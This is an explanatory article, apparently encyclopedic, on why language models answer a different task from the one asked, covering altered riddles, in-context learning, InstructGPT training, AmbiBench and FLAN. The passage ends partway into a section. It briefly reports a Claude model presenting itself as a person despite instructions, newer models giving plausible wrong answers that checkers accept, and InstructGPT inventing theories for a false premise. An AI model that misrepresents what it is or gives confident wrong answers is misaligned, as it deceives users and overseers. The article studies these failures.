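# When language models answer a different question from the one asked: modified tasks and the effect of instruction data

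## What it means for a model to answer a different question

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do a task well when it was asked to do a different one. In an old riddle, a cowboy comes to town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The riddle asks how this is possible, and the answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. If the cowboy leaves on Monday instead, nothing needs explaining, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still brings up the horse has given a good answer to the original riddle instead of the question it was asked. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to introduce its test of models and people.

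Task misidentification means responding to a task other than the one the prompt sets, whether or not the response would be right for that other task. Early language models often did this by continuing a request as if it were the opening of a longer document. Training on examples of requests with suitable responses made that much rarer, but a subtler form persists, as in the example of the cowboy's horse. Models make the same kind of mistake with familiar calculations and medical cases when someone has changed an important detail.

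### How a model comes to treat text as a request

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write, the software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, using enormous amounts of existing text, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

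For a base model, a prompt (the text a user supplies) is the start of a document, and the likely continuation depends on what sort of document it looks like. "What is the capital of Peru?" might open a quiz with the answers printed underneath or a quiz with more questions underneath. Either continuation is a sound prediction, but the user wanted the answer, Lima.

Developers narrow the possibilities with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of material. When that material pairs stated tasks with suitable responses, the procedure is called instruction tuning. Post-training covers all training after the base model, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Many recent models also have a thinking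 mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before its final answer.

A model's training distribution is the set of inputs it was trained on and how often each kind appeared. A distribution shift is a difference between those inputs and the ones the model receives in use or testing. Researchers sometimes create a shift on purpose to see whether instruction tuning teaches anything general. They leave a whole kind of task, such as translation, out of the fine-tuning data and then test the model on it. This is called a held-out task. The question about the cowboy who leaves on Monday is a far smaller shift, because it differs by only one word from text that probably appears many times in the model's training data.

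### Three failures that look alike from outside

A model that gets an altered puzzle wrong may have misidentified the task and treated the prompt as the famous puzzle throughout. It may have identified the right task but lacked the ability to do it, which is unlikely for counting three days from Friday but quite possible in mathematics. Or it may have stated the right task in its reasoning and then given an answer that fits a different one.

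*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives clear examples of that last possibility. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model, which is one trained to write long chains of reasoning, changed this to "temporarily infertile" and went on to use the Fibonacci sequence, the growing series of numbers that solves the well-known version. Another prompt included an explicit statement that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, the classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model took this for a typo and treated the problem as the Tower of Hanoi.

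Researchers cannot tell the three apart from a single wrong answer. They usually start with a modified problem, which is a well-known problem edited so that its correct answer changes. They test the same models on the original and modified problems, which together form a matched pair. Topic, phrasing and format barely differ within the pair, so they cannot explain a gap in accuracy. Researchers can also measure how often models respond to the modified problem with the original answer, which is correct for the well-known problem but wrong for the modified one, such as the horse in the Monday version. This rate is more informative than accuracy alone.

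To test for ability, researchers need problems with the same logic but without the familiar words. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. One of their original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether all of them can end up the same colour.

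They can't. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two. Adding two has the same effect on the remainder after division by three as subtracting one, so all three remainders change in the same way. They start out different (1, 0 and 2), so they stay different. If all the chameleons were the same colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have equal remainders, which is impossible.

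Changing the 13 to 15 makes the problem easy, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, which leaves every animal maroon. The context-shifted version retells this easy problem with football fans. There are 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when supporters of two different clubs meet, both switch to the third. If a model solves the football problem but fails the modified chameleon one, it has the necessary ability, and the familiar wording is the likely cause of the failure.

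The three failures then predict different patterns:

| Failure | Wrong answers to the modified problem | Context-shifted version | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentifying the task | Mostly the original answer | Mostly right | Follows the famous problem throughout |
| Lacking the ability | Scattered | Wrong about as often | Sets up the right problem, then makes errors in the steps |
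| Identifying the task and not acting on it | Mostly the original answer | Mostly right | States the changed condition, then drops or reinterprets it |

Every model that Malek and colleagues tested did better on the context-shifted versions than on the modified problems, so lack of ability cannot fully explain the worse results on the modified problems. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the context-shifted versions may be easier to read for reasons unrelated to memory. But it would be surprising if that favoured them in every model.

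The first and last rows of the table differ only in the final column, so someone has to read the reasoning. Jang and colleagues automated this. A second language model reads the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judges whether they reflect the conditions actually stated. The score is the share of correct answers among only those responses that pass:

correct responses that registered the conditions ÷ all responses that registered the conditions

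This excludes misreadings from the count, but a low score could still mean that the problem was too hard. So they also compared each paragraph of reasoning with reference solutions to the original and modified problems, and measured the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Reasoning that includes the new condition but then drifts towards the old solution shows a different failure from reasoning with an algebra mistake. Both measures depend on the model's written reasoning, which may not reveal what determined the answer.

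### The prompt as evidence about a hidden task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different problem, but it offers a useful way to think about why a model would pass over a word that settles the question. The paper examines how GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, could learn a task from examples in its prompt when its developers had never explicitly trained it to do so. Given a line saying that Albert Einstein was German, another saying that Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 put the highest probability on "Polish".

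Their explanation starts from the fact that documents hang together. A short biography tends to run from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that works out early on that it has a biography in front of it will predict the later words better. Training on next tokens therefore rewards inferring what kind of document this is. At the prompt, the same inference picks out the task. A survey of this research, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits Xie and colleagues with the first reading of the ability as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. With "task" in place of their more general "concept", and a sum in place of their integral, the formula is:

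P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is how likely the answer is given a particular task, and the second is how strongly the prompt points to that task. Lack of ability is a problem with the first factor, while misidentification is a problem with the second, which gives too much weight to the wrong task.

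Recognising the task and then not acting on it has no term of its own. In thinking mode, though, each sentence the model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one, so the weights on the possible tasks can shift partway through. The Tower of Hanoi "typo" fits this fairly well. The model's text first reflects the statement as written, then ends with the guess that the user meant the famous puzzle. Users do make typos, so the guess is not unreasonable in general, but it was wrong here.

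An example with invented numbers shows how the weighing works. Suppose the cowboy prompt, up to its last word, gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the famous riddle over a plain question about days. Suppose also that the last word, "Monday", is 4 times as probable in the plain question as in the riddle. Bayes' rule divides the riddle's odds by 4, which makes them 9 to 4, so the riddle has a probability of 9/13, or 69%. If "Monday" were 20 times as probable in the plain question, the odds would be 9 to 20 and the riddle's probability would be 31%.

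The break-even point in this example is a factor of 9. Suppose the model does either task perfectly once it has chosen one. If it samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, it mentions the horse about seven times in ten in the first case and three times in ten in the second. If it always gives the more probable answer, it mentions the horse every time in the first case and never in the second, so a modest difference in how it weighs one word can look like a complete change in its ability.

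Although "Monday" is decisive to a person, the factor might be as low as 4 for a model. One plausible reason is that the riddle circulates in several forms. Fascendini and colleagues print it once with Friday and three days, and again with Sunday and one night, so a new weekday is weak evidence of a new question. The difference between the two weekdays shows that the question has changed, and to use it a model has to compare words some distance apart.

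A prompt with many examples indicates its task more clearly than a modified riddle does. Xie and colleagues proved that, as examples accumulate, the weight on each wrong task shrinks exponentially relative to the right one, provided that each example carries enough information about the task. That information must outweigh the disturbance from the prompt's unnatural format, since ordinary biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". A modified riddle usually has only one changed detail to indicate the new question, while the rest of its wording fits the familiar one.

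There are good reasons not to take the formula too literally. The proof assumes that the training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each step) and that the language model has learned this mixture exactly. The accompanying experiments used a small artificial dataset. The theory deals with prompts made of examples, so applying it to riddles is an extension. It also doesn't cover post-training, which may change the weights a good deal.

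There is also evidence against the Bayesian reading itself. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply prior beliefs for statistical models, cites work from the same year in which models violated the martingale property. Roughly, a forecaster satisfies this property if it does not expect new data to move its forecast in any particular direction on average. A Bayesian learner must satisfy it when the order of the data doesn't matter. So the formula is best treated as a model of how outputs depend on inputs, not as a finding about what happens inside the network.

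### Does "outside the training distribution" explain anything?

A simpler explanation is that the modified riddle lies outside the training distribution, where models do badly. Jeremy Howard, who teaches the fast.ai course on machine learning, made a broader version of this claim on a podcast released in March 2026. He said that, in his experience, models are very good at combining what they have seen but go from clever to "worse than stupid" once a conversation leaves the training data.

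*Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, excerpts the interview, and one reply raised an objection that applies well beyond Howard. If a model can combine features that appeared separately in its training but never together, the "inside" of the distribution covers everything anyone has written plus whatever recombining it could produce, and it is unclear what is left outside. Any failure can be attributed afterwards to the model being outside the distribution, but the commenter argued that this explains nothing unless the failures can be predicted in advance, and was not convinced that they can. Others pointed out that there is no hard boundary between inside and outside, and one asked for tests that depart from the training data as little as possible, which a matched pair comes close to doing.

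The commenter proposed instead that models often fail because they lack context about what the user needs, and that some of their errors are correct solutions to the wrong task. A model has to serve many users who want different things, and it can distinguish them only by what they supply. More speculatively, the commenter suggested that some vacuous answers arise the same way, because the model initially has no evidence that the user wants more than something that sounds good. The evidence is one programmer's experience that long, detailed prompts bring much better results. This fits the formula, since added detail moves weight towards the intended task.

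Missing context cannot fully explain what happened with the riddle, because the Monday prompt contains everything needed to answer it. A line saying that there is no trick might still help by adding evidence for the plain reading, but the Tower of Hanoi prompt contained a similar line and the model explained it away. Sometimes the user leaves out information the model needs, but the model can also give too little weight to what the user included, and a more careful prompt will not always fix that.

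The hidden-task formula is open to the commenter's objection too. Anyone can look at a wrong answer and say that the famous riddle must have started with high odds. The formula explains the failure only if we measure the riddle's familiarity separately from the failure. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did something close to this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because the models were trained to predict the next token, they reasoned that accuracy should rise with the probability of the task, the input and the correct output, even where a fixed rule determines the answer. Tests on eleven tasks supported this prediction. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

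Fascendini and colleagues found something similar for individual riddles. They gave models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked for the rest word for word. The more closely a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong. This is a tendency across many responses, so it can't establish what happened in any single case, but a tester could measure the recitation before showing the model the altered riddle.

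## GPT-3 and InstructGPT: from continuing the text to doing the task

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, the default model for developers using its paid service. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), shows how each model responded to a prompt asking for the moon landing to be explained to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT gave an explanation, which began with people going to the moon.

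### What GPT-3 wrote instead of an answer

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes more pairs like this. When a prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments in French, none about a frog. Another prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word, and GPT-3 wrote three new definitions, each followed by the same instruction. When a prompt showed a short program and asked what one of its lists was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and didn't pick one.

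In the oddest case, the prompt asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed courgettes. The recipe stopped just before the dish went into the oven, and GPT-3 supplied the missing step, baking it uncovered at 350° for 20 to 25 minutes.

Each of these is a reasonable prediction. An instruction to write a story about a frog could easily come from a page of writing exercises, which would usually continue with more exercises rather than a finished story. A recipe that stops at sprinkling cheese over raw courgettes still needs a baking step. In terms of the hidden-task formula, GPT-3 gave a lot of weight to "continue this worksheet" and "finish this recipe", and the prompts contained little to rule those tasks out. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, called predicting the next word "very different" from doing the task a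 user wants.

Sometimes continuing the text also means doing the task. Another prompt gave GPT-3 a news article about the death of US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, followed by three numbered questions, and GPT-3 answered all three. Text laid out like that looks like a reading exercise, so answers are likely to come next. GPT-3 got the first question wrong, naming the chief justice as the person who announced the death when the article credited the court. But it was still doing the right task, unlike with the baking instructions.

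Ouyang and colleagues picked some of these prompts to illustrate a point, so the prompts don't show how common the behaviour was. They did not pick among the outputs, and they reported that GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time. The same prompt could lead to either task, depending on which tokens were sampled.

Customers learned to work around this by writing the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with what they needed. Ouyang and colleagues gave fictional examples modelled on real use, including a numbered list of baby names with the third entry left blank and a passage followed by the words "I summarized the above as:". Prompts sent to early versions of InstructGPT look much more like ordinary requests, such as one for ten science fiction books to read next.

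### Examples as a way of pointing to a task

The other common workaround was to put a few solved examples in the prompt. OpenAI had shown that GPT-3 scored higher with examples than without, and many took this to mean that the model learned the task from them on the spot. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, proposed that the examples often just show the model which already-learned task it should perform. They called this task location.

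The test case was translation from French to English. Ten pairs of sentences are too few to teach anyone French, so a model that translates well after seeing ten pairs must have learned the language in training. When GPT-3 failed without examples, it often didn't translate at all. It would continue with another French sentence or print a row of underscores, as if leaving a blank for a student to fill in.

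Reynolds and McDonell's explanation was that the model's probabilities cover the ways any person might continue the prompt, including people writing a French text or a language test, rather than how one particular person would. A good prompt therefore has to be inconsistent with the continuations the user doesn't want. Starting a new line after the French sentence helps a bit, and so does asking for a translation of "this French sentence". The most reliable formats leave almost no plausible continuation except the translation, for instance a line labelled "French:" with the sentence, followed by a line containing only the label "English:".

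They measured the effect with BLEU, a score based on how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. These are the results for Curie, the larger of the two GPT-3 models they tried:

| Prompt format | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

Curie did better with the labels and no examples than with the original format and ten examples. Adding one example to the labels made its translations worse. Reynolds and McDonell found from the outputs that the model was treating the example as an earlier part of the same story, so content from the example appeared in the translation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that examples work by teaching, since one example should then do no worse than none.

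The evidence for this argument is limited, however. It comes from one pair of languages, and on the smaller model the labels alone scored 23.5, slightly below the 25.1 that the original format reached with ten examples. OpenAI had also reported 38.3 for a model of about Curie's size with 64 examples, a test Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat. They suggested a better test, scoring the model again after removing every response that didn't attempt a translation. If examples only locate the task, most of the advantage of including them should then disappear. They left that experiment to others, but they were right to recommend that benchmarks separate failed attempts at a task from cases where the model never attempted it.

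In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on a larger scale and with a different method. They took 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, put 16 examples in each prompt, and replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, so a clearly positive film review might be labelled "negative". If models learned the task from the pairing of reviews and labels, this should have ruined their performance.

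Accuracy (or a similar score) fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all of the 12 set-ups (six models, each used in two ways). The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even when all the examples had wrong answers, models usually did much better than with no examples.

Other changes hurt performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, most of the set-ups they tested lost 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that predicted the label from the text lost 5 to 16 points. When the prompt held only texts or only labels, models did about as badly as with no examples, or worse. So the examples helped mostly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are allowed and how the two are laid out. The models had already learned to connect a glowing review with the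 word "positive" in their original training.

There were exceptions. The model GPT-J lost nearly 14 points with random labels on one dataset of financial news, and systematically reversed labels do more harm than random ones. Min and colleagues still thought examples were the easiest and least ambiguous way to specify a task, so they disagreed with Reynolds and McDonell's further claim that examples are unnecessary.

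If a model classifies reviews by sentiment even when the labels in the examples don't match the sentiment, it may also do so when the user intends the examples to show a different task. Min and colleagues noted that a model may ignore the task that the examples define and fall back on what it learned in training. This is helpful when the unusual labels are mistakes but harmful when the user chose them deliberately.

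### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Both workarounds left the extra work to the user. Ouyang and colleagues wanted GPT-3 to respond properly to a plain request, so they hired about 40 contractors to produce the training data. The training had three steps.

The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, in which contractors read prompts and wrote the responses they thought the model should give. Customers rarely sent plain instructions to a model that didn't follow them, so the contractors also wrote most of the early prompts. For every prompt, they had to infer what the user intended, and skip it if the task was very unclear. The data therefore records human judgements about which task a piece of text sets. In about 18% of the demonstration prompts, the task was to continue a text, such as the opening of a story, so InstructGPT had to learn when to continue a text rather than simply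 to stop doing it.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r. For each pair, training reduced this quantity:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

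The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the gap is 1 and the reward model gives a 73% chance that a contractor would prefer the first. A gap of 2 gives 88%. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the choice the contractor made.

The last step was reinforcement learning on customers' prompts, with the reward model doing the scoring and an algorithm called PPO adjusting the fine-tuned model. The quantity that PPO tried to increase was roughly:

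r(response) − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the demonstration model)

The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the model trained on demonstrations, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, training can produce strange responses that the reward model happens to score highly. The researchers also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at some standard tests, including translation.

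| Step | What the contractors supplied | Prompts used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A response to each prompt | 12,725 (11,295 written by contractors, 1,430 from customers) |
| Rankings | An order of preference among 4 to 9 responses | 33,207 (6,623 written by contractors, 26,584 from customers) |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing new, as the reward model did the scoring | 31,144 (all from customers) |

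Training the largest model on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. OpenAI took this as a reason to think that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because less than 2% of the original computing and data leaves little room to teach new ones. The argument is plausible and fits what Min and colleagues found about examples, but it isn't proof, because a small amount of well-chosen training can teach something new.

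### What changed, and what didn't

Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses 85% of the time.

Part of that gap arose because GPT-3 had not been told what kind of text to produce. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an introductory passage with examples that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the team used the better of the two passages. InstructGPT still won 71% of comparisons against GPT-3 with that passage. Fine-tuning on demonstrations alone was enough to beat the prompted GPT-3, and the ranking and reinforcement steps improved the results further.

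Preference is an imprecise measure of whether a model identified the right task, because people may also prefer a response for being polite, accurate or well written. The contractors separately marked whether each response failed to follow the correct instruction at all, and InstructGPT failed less often than GPT-3. But the contractors had not written the customers' prompts, so, like the models, they could only guess what the customers intended. When comparing pairs of responses, they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

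Ouyang and colleagues made another comparison that is more informative about the data. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and, separately, on T0, two collections of existing academic datasets with instructions added. Each run used about a million examples. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning, so a fairer comparison is with the model trained only on some 13,000 demonstrations. Contractors preferred the FLAN version to that model about 30% of the time, and the T0 version about 27% of the time.

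So a million examples of following instructions helped these users less than 13,000 did. The researchers thought the academic collections had the wrong mix of tasks. Academic datasets favour classification and question answering, whose answers a program can check, but these tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test favoured InstructGPT, since the test prompts came from the same source as much of its training data, but that advantage fits the broader pattern that instruction tuning worked best for the kinds of request the instructions covered.

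InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions extended somewhat beyond the kinds of requests that were common in its training data. Although that data was at least 96% English and contained little code, the model could still write the French frog story and answer questions about programs. But when the frog request was in Swedish, it wrote the story mostly in English, and its explanation of the list in the program wasn't quite right.

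InstructGPT also kept some of GPT-3's behaviour. Its response to the courgette recipe began with the same baking instruction that GPT-3 had written. It then listed ingredients, with quantities that appear nowhere in the prompt, such as a pound of minced beef. The contractor's demonstration was a plain list of nine items. InstructGPT had finished the recipe and then written the ingredient list that normally goes with one, which is similar to a shopping list but not the same.

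Ouyang and colleagues reported other failures. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT wrote that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain leave its altered state. It then offered several more theories, though it added that there was no hard evidence for them. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it said that nobody could accurately predict the result. It also did worse when a request combined several conditions, such as films from the 1930s that are set in France.

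The sock answer would be a competent response to a question of the form "why is this habit good for you?", which the prompt resembles apart from its false premise. The researchers suspected that the model answered this way because its training data contained few questions with false premises. They attributed the cannonball answer partly to having told contractors to reward humility. They didn't test either explanation, but thought that collecting examples aimed at these weaknesses would greatly reduce them.

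### AmbiBench: measuring whether a model finds the right task

A model's success on a customer's request depends on both identifying the task and being able to do it. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a test in which the tasks are trivial to do and the only difficulty is identifying them. AmbiBench is therefore the most direct measurement of task identification from this period.

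In each prompt, the model has to sort sentences into X and Y. "The hawk is in the canyon" is an X and "The director is in the museum" is a Y. The rule could be that animals are X and humans are Y, or that outdoor places are X and indoor places are Y. The next sentence, "The hiker is in the meadow", is a Y under the first rule because a hiker is human, and an X under the second because a meadow is outdoors. The six tasks form three pairs: human or animal with indoor or outdoor, religious leader with the gender of a pronoun, and proper noun with negation.

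In the experiments with random labels, a film review next to the word "positive" still reveals the task, even if the label is wrong for that review. AmbiBench avoids this problem by using the same inputs, labels and layout for both tasks in a pair. A model can therefore identify the intended task only from the instruction or from how the labels match the sentences.

In the first experiment, people and models saw two examples that fitted both rules, then classified a third sentence. The instruction either stated the rule or replaced it with the words "category withheld". With the rule withheld, people and many of the models got about half right, as expected from guessing. However, people scored 100% on the negation task, perhaps because a "not" stands out to a human reader.

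With the rule stated, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two large models trained with human feedback in the InstructGPT line, did nearly as well. Every other model did badly, even with an instruction as plain as "output X if the sentence contains an animal". Neither size nor human feedback was enough alone, since the models that did badly included the base GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, a base model of similar size from AI21, and OpenAI's smaller models trained with human feedback.

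The second experiment never stated the rule. It provided up to 20 examples, showing the correct answer after each, and the model had to infer the rule from these alone. The first example always fits both rules. Each later one has an even chance of separating them, because the two features vary independently. Even an ideal reasoner can't tell which rule is correct while both still fit, and the probability of this after n examples is (1/2)^(n−1). That is about 6% after five examples and roughly 1 in 500,000 after 20.

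Neither the models nor the 96 human participants came near this ideal. Text-davinci-002 did clearly better than the participants, who scored about the same as AI21's model and Curie, the mid-sized base GPT-3. Tamkin and colleagues warned against calling this superhuman, because participants may have been tired or distracted by the twentieth sentence. Human-feedback training again helped the largest model a lot, but it made Curie worse. By the end of the sequence, even the smallest models reliably wrote X or Y, so confusion about the format can't explain their scores. A later version of the paper added Flan-T5, another model fine-tuned on a large collection of instructions. It and a similar model, T0++, did worse than the rest, so having seen many instructions was not enough either.

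Nobody had deliberately trained these models to resolve ambiguity. Tamkin and colleagues guessed that human feedback helped because some of the contractors' prompts had combined a vague instruction with examples that made it clear. To check this, they fine-tuned the base 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on only 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. The fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002, and it appeared to do better over the first eight examples.

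A control run used the same kinds of sentences but varied only one feature within each prompt, so there was never a second rule to exclude, and it gave no improvement. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between OpenAI's models, which may have differed in size and data in ways OpenAI had not disclosed. It suggests that a model gets better at finding the task when its training data contains cases where the obvious reading could be wrong. Training on clear tasks doesn't have the same effect, at least for these very simple sentences with two possible rules.

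Tamkin and colleagues also asked the best models to name the withheld category after all 20 examples. Except for religious leaders and proper nouns, the models often couldn't, even on tasks where they sorted sentences well. A model can act on the right task and still describe the wrong one, so its description may not show whether it has identified the task.

### Since InstructGPT

All of these models are obsolete, and a current assistant that receives the moon-landing request will explain the moon landing. The remaining failures are harder to see, because a fluent solution to a slightly different problem may pass as an answer more easily than a list of further questions. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in Nature in 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on questions such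 as additions, anagrams and science problems. They sorted responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant (giving no real answer). The larger and more heavily fine-tuned models were right more often, but they also avoided questions far less, and plausible wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance. People checking these wrong answers often accepted them as correct.

Models still sometimes slip into continuing the text in front of them. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, was summarising a Reddit discussion for a user when it wrote "Many of you", as if it were posting to the forum. The same year, Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude presented itself as a physical person despite instructions to the contrary, possibly because the surrounding text resembled ordinary customer messages, which people write. Both are single incidents with other possible explanations, and they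 don't show how often this happens.

Fascendini and colleagues tested models more systematically, using altered riddles. Those models at least responded to the prompt as a question, which base GPT-3 often failed to do.

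## FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions: tests on tasks left out of training

Researchers built the FLAN and T0 collections to test, on held-out tasks, whether instruction tuning teaches a model something general or only the tasks it was trained on. OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on these collections, but the collections were not designed for OpenAI's customers.

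In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) built FLAN from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters that continued text much as GPT-3 did. When asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, LaMDA-PT wrote "The dog runs after the cat".

### From a labelled dataset to an instruction

Writing a large set of instruction examples from scratch would have taken a lot of resources, so Wei and colleagues reused 62 public datasets. Several of these cover natural language inference, the task of judging whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Each item contains both texts and a label giving the correct judgment. In one item, the premise is a transcript in which someone describes riding an exercise bike and ends with "I can't say that I really enjoy it". The hypothesis is that she really enjoys it, and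 the label marks a contradiction.

A program that only ever does inference needs no instruction. A model that handles many tasks does, and a template supplies it:

| Part of the example | Text | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The transcript | Premise |
| Instruction | "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that 'she really enjoys it'?" | Template, with the hypothesis filled in |
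| Options | Yes, No, It's impossible to say | Template |
| Response to learn | No | Label, turned into a word |

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of them reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive. Each training example used a template chosen at random. This training took about 60 hours and less than 2% as many steps as training the base model.

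OpenAI had ended its inference prompts for GPT-3 with "true, false, or neither? answer:", the usual kind of workaround for base models. FLAN's templates were worded roughly like requests to a person.

### Why a whole kind of task has to be left out

If the researchers had left out only the dataset with the exercise bike and kept the other inference datasets in training, the model would have been trained on thousands of similar pairs with similar answers. A good score on the missing dataset would then be weak evidence that the model can handle an unfamiliar instruction.

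To avoid this, Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by kind of task. They counted a dataset as unseen only if its entire cluster was missing from the fine-tuning data, so they trained a separate model for each cluster they tested. They also left out closely related tasks. For example, the model they tested on inference had no paraphrase training, because two sentences are paraphrases if each implies the other.

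The boundaries between clusters are still a matter of judgement, and similar wording can appear in more than one. BoolQ, a dataset in the reading comprehension cluster, pairs a passage with a yes-or-no question. One of FLAN's prompts for it begins the question with "Can we conclude that", just as the inference template does. Reading comprehension stayed in the training data when inference was held out, so the model had probably been trained on something very close to the test. Leaving out the inference datasets therefore doesn't guarantee that the request is new to the model.

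### What FLAN gained, and over what

With no examples in either model's prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It still beat GPT-3 on 10 of them when only GPT-3 was given examples. These counts use the template that scored best on a separate set of labelled questions, an advantage that a user writing a single prompt doesn't have.

But GPT-3's scores may have had a similar advantage. The T0 team tested GPT-3 with ten prompts on RTE, an inference dataset with two possible answers. OpenAI's published prompt scored 58.8%, below the 63.5% OpenAI had reported, and the other nine had a median of about 53%, close to guessing.

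A comparison with FLAN's own base model is more useful for separating ability from task identification. These are some of the results, with FLAN's scores averaged over its templates:

| Held-out task | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| German to English (BLEU) | 20.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, SST-2 (accuracy, guessing gives 50%) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
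| Inference, ANLI round 2 (accuracy, guessing gives 33%) | 39.9 | 37.5 | 43.9 |

On the first three tasks, the base model with five examples did almost as well as FLAN with none. The base model could clearly already translate and classify reviews, and mostly needed the prompt to show which task to do, as Reynolds and McDonell's idea of task location would predict. On inference, however, examples didn't help the base model at all, while instruction tuning helped somewhat. Either the tuning taught a skill that carried over to inference, or the examples failed to convey the task.

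The first column probably understates the base model's performance. Plain instructions barely worked on it, so Wei and colleagues used the prompts OpenAI had written for GPT-3, without adjusting them.

If instruction tuning mainly helps a model find the task, it should help little when the task is simply to continue the text. FLAN's results roughly fit this prediction. It beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, many of which were laid out as unfinished sentences or paragraphs. Instructions can even lower accuracy. On HellaSwag, where the model must say how a short passage continues, T0's median accuracy was 33.65% with instructions and 57.93% without them.

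When a user asked FLAN to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead of answering it. FLAN had been trained on many translation tasks, and phrases like "in Danish" usually appear in translation requests.

### Three changes to the recipe

Wei and colleagues ran three ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a procedure to see how much it matters.

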